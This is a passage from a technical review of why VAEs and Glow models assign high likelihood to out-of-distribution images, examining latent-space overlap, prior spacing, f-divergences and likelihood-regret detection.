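For both the VAE and Glow with bimodal priors, histograms of the first latent coordinate show the digits in what Kamoi and Kobayashi call "out-of-distribution areas", with little overlap with the clothes. In the models with unimodal priors, each trained on a single class, the digits overlap heavily with the clothes even in the coordinate where the digits' mean shifted most, and the overlap is heaviest in Glow.

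They also decoded the centres of the priors to see which images the densest codes produce. For the VAE with a bimodal prior, the images at the two peaks resembled the clothes assigned to them. For the VAE with a unimodal prior, the image at the centre was unlike the training data, which fits the idea that a single peak leaves unfamiliar images in a dense region. The results for Glow were less clear, because the centre of its unimodal prior decoded to something like a training image but some random samples did not look like clothes.

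From the likelihoods and the histograms together, Kamoi and Kobayashi infer that the choice of prior contributes to the paradox. Their reasoning has four premises:

1. The training images form distant clusters, while the usual prior has one peak.
2. A model that has to map one onto the other leaves likely regions where OOD images can land.
3. Giving the prior one peak per cluster moves the digits out of those regions and lowers their likelihood.
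4. Models with one class and one peak still overlap with the digits, so the separation of the clusters in latent space does the work, not the simpler training data.

Trousers and sneakers do form distinct clusters, but Kamoi and Kobayashi chose those two classes from ten. The original paradox arose with all of Fashion-MNIST, which includes pullovers, coats and shirts that are much harder to tell apart. An experiment on two well-separated classes can show that the prior affects the likelihood, but not that topology mismatch caused the failure on the full dataset.

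It is also unclear why digits should land in the region that a mismatch leaves open. The toy OOD points lay exactly in the gap between the clusters, but handwritten digits are not intermediate between types of clothing. The argument predicts too much density on images between the clusters but gives little reason to expect it elsewhere. It also doesn't explain why the failure occurs in only one direction. MNIST has clusters too, yet a Glow trained on MNIST with a unimodal prior correctly gives Fashion-MNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST.

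The single-class figures can be used to test more directly the claim that matching the number of clusters lowers the digits' likelihood. *Piecewise Normalizing Flows* (2023) avoids bridges by clustering the data before training and fitting a separate flow with a Gaussian prior to each cluster. Kamoi and Kobayashi had already trained the parts for such a model, one Glow on trousers and one on sneakers. An equal mixture of the two would have a separate piece for each class and so no topology mismatch between them. Its density for any image is at least half the density under the sneaker model, so its average negative log-likelihood on the digits is at most 1595.10 + log 2, or about 1596.

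This is only 224 nats above the ordinary Glow trained on both classes, whereas the bimodal prior raised the figure by 1308. For the VAEs, the same calculation gives at most 1579, below the unimodal model's 1648. Matching the topology in this way would therefore account for at most about a sixth of Glow's improvement and none of the VAE's, so something else about the bimodal prior must produce the rest.

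Kamoi and Kobayashi attribute the result to the separation in latent space. Their main pair of histograms seems to support this, but the two models it compares differ in several ways. The Glow with the bimodal prior was trained on trousers and sneakers with their labels, and its histogram shows the coordinate that contains the peaks. The Glow with the unimodal prior was trained on sneakers alone, and its histogram shows the 613th coordinate. A fairer comparison would use the unimodal Glow trained on both classes, which is already in the table of likelihoods, and plot the digits in both models with the coordinate chosen by the same rule.

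The labels matter because they determine which differences between images the model spreads across 100 units of latent space. Assigning each image of trousers or sneakers to one of the two peaks at random would separate the labels' effect from that of the prior's shape, because the prior would still have two distant peaks but they would no longer correspond to kinds of clothing. The paper does not include this experiment.

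Other work suggests that a prior with several peaks need not place codes far apart. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues discuss a version of Glow with one Gaussian per class. They found that the centres of these Gaussians were closer together than one might expect, and that one class's Gaussian could assign higher likelihood to images from other classes. A prior can also cause problems unrelated to its number of peaks. In *The Tilted Variational Autoencoder*, Floto, Kremer and Nica blame the standard Gaussian because its dense region occupies too little volume in high dimensions.

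### How much the spacing explains

What sets Kamoi and Kobayashi's prior apart is the enormous distance between its peaks, and a short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that this distance matters a great deal. The log-density of a Gaussian with variance 1 falls by d²/2 at a distance d from its peak. Suppose that a digit has the value 0 in Glow's first latent coordinate. Under the unimodal prior, this is the densest value possible. Under the bimodal prior, it is 50 units from either peak and costs

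50²/2 = 1250 nats.

A single coordinate out of 784 could account for about 96% of the 1308-nat rise observed for Glow, with no change in the other coordinates or the volume term. If Kamoi and Kobayashi had placed the peaks at −100 and 100, the penalty for a digit at 0 would have been 5000 nats. The size of the improvement may thus mostly reflect how far from 0 they chose to place the peaks before training.

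This depends on where the digits lie. Kamoi and Kobayashi describe the digits as separate from the clothes in the histograms but give no coordinate. The midpoint fits that description, but so do many other positions. A code 25 units from the nearest peak would also look clearly separate, but its log-density under the prior would be only about 312 nats lower than at the peak. The remaining thousand or so nats would then have to come from the other coordinates or the volume term, both of which can differ between two separately trained networks.

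Their experiments on spacing support the calculation. When they varied the distance between the peaks, the likelihood of the digits changed strongly, while that of held-out clothes stayed about the same. One would not expect this from topology alone, because two Gaussians with variance 1 and peaks 10 units apart have an overlap coefficient of less than one in a million and are already separate for practical purposes. Moving them farther apart does not make the prior match the data any better, but it lowers the likelihood of points that land between them.

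The shape of the peaks had a similar effect. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that Gaussian tails were too heavy, so the peaks had to be very far apart to lower the digits' likelihood. They also tried a generalized Gaussian, whose log-density falls with the fourth power of the distance from the peak. With variance 1, it falls by about d⁴/8.75 at distance d. Ten units from the peak, the fall is about 1140 nats, compared with 50 for an ordinary Gaussian. The generalized Gaussian lowered the digits' likelihood at much smaller spacings, as expected if the reduction comes mainly from the prior's tails.

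The VAE fits the calculation less well. A digit halfway between peaks at −75 and 75 would produce a rise of 75²/2, or about 2812 nats, but the observed rise was only 1174. If the prior alone caused this rise, the digits might all lie about 48 units from the nearest peak, or about four in ten might lie at the midpoint and the rest close to a peak. A VAE's likelihood also depends on how well the decoder reproduces the digit, and this could differ by hundreds of nats between the two models. We can therefore infer little from the average about where the codes lie, except that they cannot all be at the midpoint unless something else offsets more than half of the predicted rise.

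A large spacing between the peaks turns any separation into a large penalty, but it doesn't explain why the digits' codes end up away from both peaks. One possible reason is that training fixes the first coordinate near −50 or 50 for the two kinds of clothing but leaves it free for everything else. A digit that shares some features with trousers and some with sneakers could easily get a value in between. If so, the bimodal prior would be useful for detecting many unfamiliar images, but this would not show that the unimodal prior caused the original failure.

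### More classes and colour images

The benefit shrank as the data became more varied. Kamoi and Kobayashi next trained models on four Fashion-MNIST classes: T-shirts, trousers, sneakers and bags. For the VAE, they placed each class's peak at 150 on a separate coordinate. This arrangement did not work for Glow, so they put all four peaks on the first coordinate, at 0, 200, 400 and 600. The four-peaked models still showed the likelihood paradox, though less strongly than the one-peaked models.

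For the colour images, even a single CIFAR-10 class was too diverse. Kamoi and Kobayashi used the k-means algorithm to split the airplane and deer classes into four groups each, based on similarity in pixel values, and trained on one group from each class. The peaks were at −100 and 100 for the VAE and at −200 and 200 for Glow.

The bimodal priors lowered the likelihood of SVHN's house numbers in both models, though the effect in Glow was limited. The histograms differed from those for the digits. The codes of the house numbers lay near those of the CIFAR-10 images, so unfamiliar images do not always end up in the gap between the peaks. Kamoi and Kobayashi suspect that the groups were still too diverse for Glow, and that their mixing step may not have removed enough of the link between latent coordinates and positions in the image. Another possibility is that k-means grouped the photographs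 largely by colour and brightness, in which case a house number with similar colours could land near one of the peaks.

At this spacing, the log prior density at the midpoint would be 20,000 nats lower than at a peak, or 9.4 bits per dimension for a colour image with 3,072 values. A limited effect on the likelihood rules out such a large drop for most of the house numbers, unless the volume term offset it. But a code 20 units from a peak would still look close to it on an axis 400 units long, and its log prior density would be only 200 nats lower than at the peak, or less than 0.1 bits per dimension.

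Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats. To cancel this difference through the first coordinate alone, the code of an SVHN image would have to lie about 68 units from the nearest peak. The weak effect on Glow's likelihood is therefore to be expected from codes near the peaks. The two findings are not independent evidence about the cause, because the coordinate in the histogram also enters the likelihood through the prior.

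## Overlap in one coordinate and overlap in the whole code

Kamoi and Kobayashi draw conclusions about whole codes from histograms of single coordinates. The separation they found under the bimodal prior must also hold for the whole code, but the overlap they found under the unimodal prior may exist only in the coordinate they plotted.

### Why only a gap is proof

The overlap coefficient also works for whole codes, with the integral taken over all coordinates at once. This joint overlap can never exceed the overlap in any single coordinate. A histogram of one coordinate puts every code with a similar value there into the same bin, whatever its other 783 entries are. It therefore merges a huge number of small cells of latent space, and merging bins can raise the measured overlap but never lower it. If p and q are the densities of the whole codes, and p₁ and q₁ are the densities of the first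 coordinate alone, then

∫ min(p, q) dz ≤ ∫ min(p₁, q₁) dz₁.

This holds because the integral of the smaller of two densities over the remaining coordinates is at most the smaller of their separate integrals. It is a case of the data-processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Someone who guesses an image's dataset from the whole code can ignore all but one coordinate, so they can do at least as well as someone who has only that coordinate.

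The overlap in any one coordinate is an upper limit on the joint overlap. If one coordinate has an overlap of 0.05, the joint overlap is at most 0.05, but if it has an overlap of 0.95, the joint overlap could be anything from 0 to 0.95. Checking more coordinates can only lower the limit. Kamoi and Kobayashi's rule of plotting the coordinate where the digits' mean shifted most is a sensible way to look for a low upper limit, but no choice of coordinate guarantees that the joint overlap is above 0.

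### Many small shifts

Suppose the held-out codes follow a standard Gaussian with 784 coordinates, and the OOD codes follow the same distribution except that each coordinate has mean 0.2 instead of 0. In any one coordinate, the overlap is 2Φ(−0.1), or 92%, and the two histograms look almost the same.

The distance between the two centres grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. Over the whole code it is 0.2 × √784 = 5.6, so the joint overlap is 2Φ(−2.8), or about 0.5%.

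| Coordinates used | Distance between the centres | Overlap | Error rate of the best guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 46% |
| 25 | 1 | 0.62 | 31% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 400 | 4 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 784 | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.3% |

The best guesser in the last row adds up all the entries of the code. The sum has a mean of 0 for held-out codes and 156.8 for OOD codes, with a standard deviation of 28 for both. The random variation in different coordinates partly cancels in the sum, but the shifts all add up. No rule for picking a single coordinate would have helped, because all 784 histograms look alike.

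### Correlated coordinates

Two distributions can also differ without any shift. If two coordinates each follow a standard Gaussian but have a correlation of 0.8, each histogram matches the prior exactly, with an overlap of 1. But the two values tend to lie close together, so their difference has a variance of 0.4, compared with 2 under the prior.

The KL divergence of this pair from the prior is

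−½ log(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.51 nats.

When we draw pairs from the correlated distribution, their log-density under it is on average 0.51 nats higher than under the prior. A code with 784 entries can hold 392 such pairs. If the pairs are independent, their divergences add up to about 200 nats, and the joint overlap with the prior is less than 10⁻²⁸, even though all 784 histograms still match the prior perfectly.

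Jiang and colleagues use the same correlated pair to show that projecting onto another direction can reveal a difference that doesn't appear along the coordinate axes. Along the diagonal where one coordinate rises as the other falls, the pair has a variance of 1/5, compared with 1 for the prior, and the overlap is 0.63. They also cite a theorem that, under a mild condition on the moments, projecting any two distinct distributions onto a randomly chosen direction will almost surely reveal a difference between them.

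The theorem gives no minimum size for that difference, and in high dimensions it can be tiny. With 392 correlated pairs, the variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.04, which leaves an overlap of about 0.99. In the example with small shifts, the shift along a random direction is typically about 0.2, no larger than in a single coordinate. A detector built on random projections would need many codes to detect either difference. Some directions separate the distributions well, but one has to find them from the data.

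### Splitting the divergence into two parts

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models*, give a formula that covers both examples. Let q be the distribution of n-dimensional codes and qᵢ the distribution of coordinate i alone. Then

KL(q ‖ N(0, I)) = KL(q ‖ q₁q₂…qₙ) + Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ N(0, 1)).

The term before the plus sign, the total correlation, measures how far the distribution of the codes is from one in which each coordinate keeps its own distribution but is independent of the rest. It is zero only if the coordinates are independent. The sum after the plus sign adds up each coordinate's divergence from the prior. The formula follows from multiplying and dividing the ratio of q to the prior by the product q₁q₂…qₙ. The logarithm then splits into two terms, one of which splits into n terms because the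 standard Gaussian is also a product over coordinates.

A histogram of one coordinate reflects only one term of the sum and doesn't show the total correlation. In the example with small shifts, the total correlation is zero and each coordinate contributes 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats to a divergence of 15.7 nats. In the example with correlated pairs, every term of the sum is zero, and the whole divergence of 200 nats comes from the total correlation.

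The split between the two parts depends on the axes. If we rotate the correlated pair by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are independent and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The divergence is still 0.51 nats, but all of it now comes from the coordinates' own terms, and a histogram of either coordinate would differ from the prior. The prior is a standard Gaussian, which has the same shape along any set of axes. The mixing step that Kamoi and Kobayashi added to their Glow could therefore have made differences between digits and clothes either more or less visible in a single coordinate, and we cannot tell which from the histograms alone.

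The formula also requires a reference with independent coordinates. The coordinates of held-out codes from a real model may be somewhat correlated, so a fair comparison would require calculating both parts for the held-out codes as well as the OOD codes.

### How large the total should be

Zhang and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the total divergence of OOD codes from the prior must be large. They assume that the divergence between two different image datasets is large. An invertible map preserves this divergence, so the OOD codes are far from the in-distribution codes. Training brings the in-distribution codes close to the prior, which suggests that the OOD codes are far from the prior too.

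For an ordinary distance, the last step would follow directly from the triangle inequality, but KL divergence does not obey it. Zhang and colleagues could justify the step rigorously only when the OOD codes were roughly Gaussian. For other codes, they had to treat the distribution of in-distribution codes as practically the same as the prior.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Stability of KL Divergence under Gaussian Perturbations*, remove the restriction on the OOD codes. Let P be any distribution with a finite second moment, and let N₁ and N₂ be Gaussians. If KL(P ‖ N₁) is large and KL(N₁ ‖ N₂) is at most a small number ε, then

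KL(P ‖ N₂) ≥ KL(P ‖ N₁) − O(√ε).

Here P stands for the OOD codes, N₁ for the in-distribution codes and N₂ for the prior. Pan and colleagues also prove that the √ε rate is the best possible in general.

It is doubtful whether real models satisfy the conditions. The in-distribution codes must be nearly Gaussian, and ε is a total over all coordinates, not an average. The small Glow that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needed about 0.11 bits per dimension more than the full-size version. No model can need fewer bits on average than the true distribution, so the small model diverges from that distribution by at least this gap, or about 234 nats per image. Its in-distribution codes diverge from the prior by the same amount, so either their best Gaussian approximation is not close to the prior, or the codes are not close to Gaussian. The conclusion may well be true anyway, since the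 divergence between photographs and house numbers is probably far larger than 234 nats, but the theorem does not guarantee it for this model.

Even if the total divergence were guaranteed to be large, we would not know how it splits into the two parts. Zhang and colleagues write only that a large divergence "allows" a large total correlation. We would have to measure real OOD codes to find out whether they have one.

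### Correlations in real codes

Total correlation is hard to estimate for hundreds of coordinates, so Zhang and colleagues used ordinary correlation coefficients instead. They trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, encoded several datasets and calculated the coefficient for every pair of latent coordinates. The coordinates were more strongly correlated in the codes of MNIST and notMNIST, a dataset of letters, than in those of Fashion-MNIST. They found the same pattern in all their experiments, including those with Glow trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CelebA.

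These measurements cover only part of each code. Zhang and colleagues used the usual multi-scale Glow and kept the output of its last stage, which has 768 of the 3,072 entries. Kamoi and Kobayashi's Glow didn't have multiple stages, so its codes could be more or less correlated than the partial codes measured here.

Correlation coefficients capture all the dependence between coordinates only if the codes are jointly Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they are, using 2,000 codes from each dataset. Under the Fashion-MNIST model, the p-values were 0.95 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.23 for notMNIST and 0.07 for MNIST, all above the usual threshold of 0.05. This does not prove that the codes are Gaussian, and MNIST only just passed. If they are, each coordinate's histogram has the same bell shape as the prior and can differ from it only in centre and width.

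Zhang and colleagues also found stronger correlations in OOD codes for VAEs, using sampled codes with 8 to 32 coordinates. With these codes, all the OOD datasets failed the normality test, so the correlation coefficients may miss some of the dependence between coordinates.

Estimating correlations requires large samples, because even independent coordinates have slightly nonzero correlation coefficients in a finite sample. 784 coordinates form 306,936 pairs, so these small errors add up. If we fit a Gaussian to 10,000 codes drawn from the prior itself, its total correlation is about 16 nats instead of 0. With 1,000 codes it is about 225 nats, which is more than the true total correlation in the example with 392 correlated pairs. So, as with histograms, we should compare the OOD codes with an equal number of held-out codes.

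One of Zhang and colleagues' results meets this condition. They took groups of 250 images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes, and scored each group by the standard deviation of its correlation coefficients. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, this score separated the two kinds of group with an AUROC above 0.9. All the groups were the same size, so sampling error alone cannot explain the difference. The score also ignores the mean and spread of each coordinate, which are the main things a histogram shows.

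In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested how much information about a dataset is in the means and correlations of its codes. They encoded notMNIST with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted a Gaussian to the codes, using their mean and full covariance matrix. They then drew new codes from this Gaussian instead of the prior and decoded them. The resulting images were blurred but resembled notMNIST letters. The same procedure worked with MNIST, SVHN and CelebA.

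This shows that the OOD codes differ from the prior in their means, their covariances or both, but it does not isolate the effect of the correlations. Zhang and colleagues mention that another group obtained similar images using only the mean of the codes. Shifts in the means contribute to the terms for individual coordinates, as in the example with 784 small shifts. A useful control would fit a Gaussian with the same means and variances but no correlations, and check whether letters still appear.

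### Image edges in the codes

The correlations correspond to visible digit edges, which *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* shows in the codes of RealNVP and Glow models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Noise partly hides the edges. Some of this noise arises because pixel values are whole numbers and flows need continuous inputs, so a random number between 0 and 1 is added to each pixel before encoding. The same image therefore gets a slightly different code each time. Averaging the codes from 40 such encodings made the edges much clearer, which fits a pattern that is weak in each coordinate but consistent across many.

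The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar images was clearest when batch normalization ran in training mode. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using a mean and a variance, which normally come from the training set but in training mode come from the batch being processed. When the RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST ran in this mode, the code of a clothing image had no visible structure, while the code of a handwritten 7 still had the shape of a 7.

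In training mode, however, an image's code depends on the other images in its batch, so these codes are not the ones used to compute the usual likelihoods. The contrast was also weaker in normal use. For a RealNVP trained on CelebA faces, some edges of a face were still visible in its code, so visible edges alone don't show that an image is out-of-distribution.

Coupling layers probably explain the edges. Each layer predicts some pixels from others, often their neighbours, and subtracts the prediction. The predictions are less accurate at edges than in flat areas, so the remaining errors trace the outlines of the image. Neighbouring entries along an outline would then tend to have related errors. When Zhang and colleagues encoded CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with a Glow trained on SVHN, they found such local correlation in almost all channels of the code, with each entry correlating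 most strongly with its neighbours.

In a final experiment, *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* changed part of the code directly. A RealNVP trained on CelebA encoded images from CelebA, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Independent draws from the prior then replaced the entries for a 10-by-10 square in the middle of each image, and the model decoded the result. The surroundings stayed almost unchanged, but part of a face appeared in the square, even when the image showed a house number. The original entries had encoded part of that number, and replacing them with draws from the prior produced the content the model was trained on.

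## What overlap means in a VAE and in Glow

A flow such as Glow keeps all the information in an image, so the outline of a house number or a digit can survive in its code. A VAE's encoder has to discard most of the detail. When the histograms for digits and clothes overlap, the images must therefore still have different codes in Glow, but they may share codes in a VAE.

### Glow preserves the overlap between images

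Zhang and colleagues apply a known theorem about f-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ. Each has the form

D(p ‖ q) = ∫ q(x) φ(p(x)/q(x)) dx,

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, and φ(t) = ½|t − 1| gives the total variation distance, which is 1 minus the overlap coefficient. The theorem states that an invertible smooth map, if its inverse is also smooth, leaves every f-divergence unchanged.

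A flow doesn't change the f-divergence between two datasets, because it changes both densities at each point by the same factor. Suppose one dataset has density 0.6 at some point and the other 0.2, and the flow doubles the volume around that point. Both densities halve, to 0.3 and 0.1, because the same probability now fills twice the volume, and their ratio is still 3. An f-divergence averages a function of this ratio, weighted by the probability in each region, and the flow changes neither.

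In Glow, the joint overlap of the codes therefore equals the overlap of the images. If MNIST and Fashion-MNIST share no images, their codes have a joint overlap of 0, even if all 784 single-coordinate histograms overlap heavily.

Glow decodes the code of a handwritten 4 to that same handwritten 4. A sneaker with the same code would also decode to the 4, so no sneaker can have that code. Even if every coordinate of a digit's code lies within the range of the training codes, this does not necessarily mean that the model has encoded the digit as clothing.

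Zhang and colleagues showed something similar with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST. They encoded OOD images and rescaled each code to a length of √768, or about 27.7, which is close to the length of nearly every draw from their 768-dimensional prior. The rescaled codes still decoded to images like the originals. *Invertible generative models for inverse problems* reported a related result in 2019 for a Glow trained on celebrity faces. The model helped recover pictures of a car, a house door and butterfly wings from incomplete measurements, and the codes of these pictures were shorter than those of noisy, unnatural images.

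The theorem holds for any weights and any prior, so changing the prior cannot change the joint overlap between two given sets of images. When Kamoi and Kobayashi gave Glow a bimodal prior, they made the difference between digits and clothes visible in one coordinate, and possibly much larger in distance, but they did not separate any shared codes.

Distance is a separate consideration because f-divergences don't measure it. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 whose first decimal is even have an overlap of 0 with those whose first decimal is odd. Yet the two sets alternate along the whole interval, and a histogram with bins 0.2 wide would show them overlapping completely. The codes of digits could be scattered among those of clothes in a similar way.

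### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns distributions, but researchers have only samples. Two random halves of a test set may share no images even though they come from the same distribution, whose overlap with itself is 1. Researchers also can't measure the joint overlap with a histogram of the whole code. Even with two bins per coordinate, 784 coordinates give 2^784 cells, so 10,000 images would leave nearly all of them empty.

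It is thus an assumption that two image distributions share no images. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, on the grounds that each image belongs to only one dataset. It is hard to doubt for digits and sneakers but less safe for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since a small photograph of a dog could come from either. Adding noise to pixel values, as flows do, does not undermine the assumption, because rounding down recovers the original image.

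Computers also carry out the inversion with limited precision. Inverting a coupling layer involves dividing by its scale, so a scale of 0.1 magnifies a rounding error tenfold, and ten such layers can magnify it ten billion times. In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) encoded and decoded images with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images from each OOD dataset.

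| Images | Share for which inversion gave infinite errors |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| SVHN | 0% |
| Places (scenes) | 24.9% |
| Texture | 37.0% |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% |
| Random noise | 100% |

Glow reconstructed the house numbers as accurately as the CIFAR-10 images, so the argument about disjoint codes holds in practice for that pair. For the images it failed to reconstruct, Behrmann and colleagues conclude that even the likelihood is not meaningful, because the change-of-variables formula no longer applies. Since training stabilises the inverse only around the training data, it is worth checking that OOD codes decode back to their inputs before relying on Glow's invertibility.

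### A VAE can give different images the same code

Kamoi and Kobayashi's VAE reduces 784 pixel values to 50 latent coordinates. No continuous map between spaces of different dimension is invertible, so the theorem does not apply, as Zhang and colleagues note. An encoder could be one-to-one on its training images, which fill only a small part of pixel space, but nothing guarantees this for unfamiliar images. Encoding can raise the overlap between two datasets but never lower it. If a dataset of digits and a dataset of sneakers have no images in common, their codes can have any joint overlap from 0 to 1.

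Suppose an encoder trained on trousers and sneakers mainly records the kind of item and its width and length. A handwritten 1 is a narrow, upright, light shape, so it could get the same code as a pair of trousers. The decoder receives only the code, so it would produce the same picture for both.

Reconstructions can therefore help interpret overlapping histograms. If the VAE reconstructs the 1 as trousers, its code probably coincides with those of trousers, and the large reconstruction error reveals the mismatch. If the VAE reconstructs a recognisable 1, the code must differ from those that decode to trousers, and the histograms do not show the difference. This comparison does not help with Glow, which reconstructs every image exactly unless there is a numerical failure.

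Published results differ on which of these happens. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST reconstructed digits surprisingly well, as did one trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers. Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024), in *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, found instead that a VAE trained on MNIST reconstructed images from other datasets, and even images with shuffled pixels, as digit-like images. They report equivalent results for VAEs trained on Fashion-MNIST and on chest X-rays, so the training set does not explain the disagreement. The architectures also differed, and a code with more active coordinates can carry more detail about an unfamiliar image.

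Some recent detectors still depend on poor reconstruction. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) trains a VAE on the internal states of a world model (a network that predicts how an environment will change) and relies on it reconstructing unseen states badly. Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use latent distance. They add a training penalty that keeps in-distribution codes in a compact region, and use reconstructions as a further aid. The penalty makes a code's position more informative about familiar images, but it does not constrain where the encoder places unfamiliar ones.

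The position of the whole code can be misleading in a VAE. Xiao and colleagues tested a score based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a code lies from the training codes, accounting for their spread and correlations. The score detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.877 when the VAE was trained on Fashion-MNIST. When the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.279 for SVHN and 0.027 for MNIST, which means that images from these two datasets usually scored as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

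Overlap can be the correct result. If an image carries no information about the latent variables, the right distribution over its codes is the prior. Catoni and colleagues require this for images with zero contrast. If the codes of ordinary images match the prior, codes sampled for such uninformative images would overlap with them completely, and the sign of trouble would be the large variance σ², not the codes' position.

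The encoder of a standard VAE does not reliably produce wider Gaussians for unfamiliar inputs. In the VAE that Catoni and colleagues trained on MNIST, the Gaussians were no wider for unfamiliar images than for digits. When they added a latent variable that scales the decoder's output, the Gaussians widened for unfamiliar images, as they should. This change could increase the overlap in the histogram of sampled codes, even though the model represented its uncertainty better.

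### The aggregated posterior

The average of the encoder's Gaussians over a dataset is called the aggregated posterior, q(z). A histogram of sampled codes estimates one coordinate of it, while a histogram of posterior means leaves out the width of the Gaussians. The average divergence penalty in VAE training splits into two parts:

average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information, the average amount of information a sampled code carries about its image. Only the other part measures how far the codes as a whole depart from the prior. For example, suppose the means in one coordinate follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.9, and every σ² is 0.1. The sampled codes then match the standard Gaussian prior exactly, but the average penalty is ½(0.9 + 0.1 − log 0.1 − 1), or about 1.15 nats, all of it mutual information. A large penalty therefore does not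 show that the codes as a whole depart from the prior.

*Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) shows that the distribution of a VAE's latent codes can differ from the prior even when training reaches the best possible value of the VAE objective.

The resulting holes in latent space can be widespread. *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference* drew codes from the prior and selected those with low density under the aggregated posterior. These codes were scattered throughout the prior and decoded to poor images, with thickened lines for coloured MNIST and strong white backgrounds for CelebA and CIFAR-10.

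*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (2025) deals with such holes by scoring new codes against a density fitted to the training codes.

### Unused coordinates

If the VAE has stopped using a latent coordinate, the codes sampled for that coordinate follow the prior for both sneakers and digits, so the coordinate can create trivial overlap between them.

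Such coordinates are common. *Unscented Autoencoder* (2023) describes a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 in which more than half of the 128 coordinates nearly equalled the prior. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics* (2026), Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes trained a VAE with 128 coordinates on MNIST, and all but about 11 collapsed. If sampled codes from two datasets had an overlap of 0.3 in each of those 11 coordinates and 1 in the other 117, the average overlap would be 0.94, mostly because of the unused coordinates.

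The usual test, whether the variance of the means exceeds 0.01, identifies these coordinates well. Across 180 models, Clapham and colleagues found that it disagreed with a more careful criterion on fewer than 1% of coordinates. Active and inactive coordinates have such different variances that almost any threshold between them gives the same answer. But researchers usually apply the test to familiar data, and some coordinates are active only for certain inputs, so it makes sense to calculate the variance for the OOD images too.

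Posterior means can contain information even when their variance is small. Clapham and colleagues rescaled the collapsed coordinates and recovered class labels and other properties of the images from them. A tiny gap between two sets of means may therefore reflect a real difference between the images, even in a coordinate that the decoder does not use.

Collapsed coordinates also affect correlations between the means. Clapham and colleagues found average absolute correlations of 0.17 to 0.23 for collapsed coordinates and 0.03 to 0.04 among active ones. Earlier work had found that these correlations disappear in sampled codes, where random noise swamps the tiny variation in the means.

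This helps in judging the stronger correlations that Zhang and colleagues found in the OOD codes of VAEs, in both the means and the sampled codes. Unused coordinates might explain some of the correlation in the means, but they don't explain the correlation in the sampled codes well. The OOD codes also failed normality tests, but this is weaker evidence of a difference because in-distribution codes sometimes failed too.

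Glow has no unused coordinates in this sense. If one coordinate were random noise unrelated to the image, the remaining 783 would have to encode all 784 pixel values, which is impossible for a smooth invertible map. When a Glow coordinate has the same histogram for two datasets, the difference between them must lie in other coordinates or in how the coordinates vary together.

### Encoder error and likelihood regret

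Even an active coordinate can be misleading, because the encoder may produce a poor code. A VAE uses one network to encode every image instead of searching for the best Gaussian for each. *Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) calls the resulting loss the amortization gap. *The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) distinguishes it from the approximation gap, which remains even with the best Gaussian because the true distribution of codes is not Gaussian. It notes that the amortization gap is often larger.

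Training reduces this gap only for images like those in the training set. An encoder trained only on clothes learns features that distinguish clothes, and may respond to a digit's strokes as if they were sleeves or soles. It could then place the digit among the clothes even if the decoder has a much better code for it elsewhere.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found an example of this in sparse autoencoders, which represent data with a small number of active features and have no prior like a VAE's. A larger encoder produced nearly perfect codes for familiar data, but it mapped every test input that combined the latent variables in a new way onto a combination from the training set. Methods that searched for a code separately for each input could recover the variables almost perfectly, given enough measurements. The experiment shows that an encoder can create overlap, but it used a toy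 dataset, so it doesn't show how often this happens with images.

Xiao and colleagues turned encoder error into a detection score called likelihood regret. They compute it for one image at a time:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood using the encoder's original output.
2. Keep the decoder fixed and adjust μ and σ, or the encoder's weights, to maximise the VAE's lower bound for this image alone.
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again and subtract the original estimate.

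A familiar image should gain little, because the encoder already gives it a good code, while an unfamiliar image may gain much more. The table gives the AUROC of the ordinary likelihood and of both versions of the regret. LSUN is a dataset of scene photographs.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Regret, refitting the encoder | Regret, refitting μ and σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.967 |
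| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.640 |

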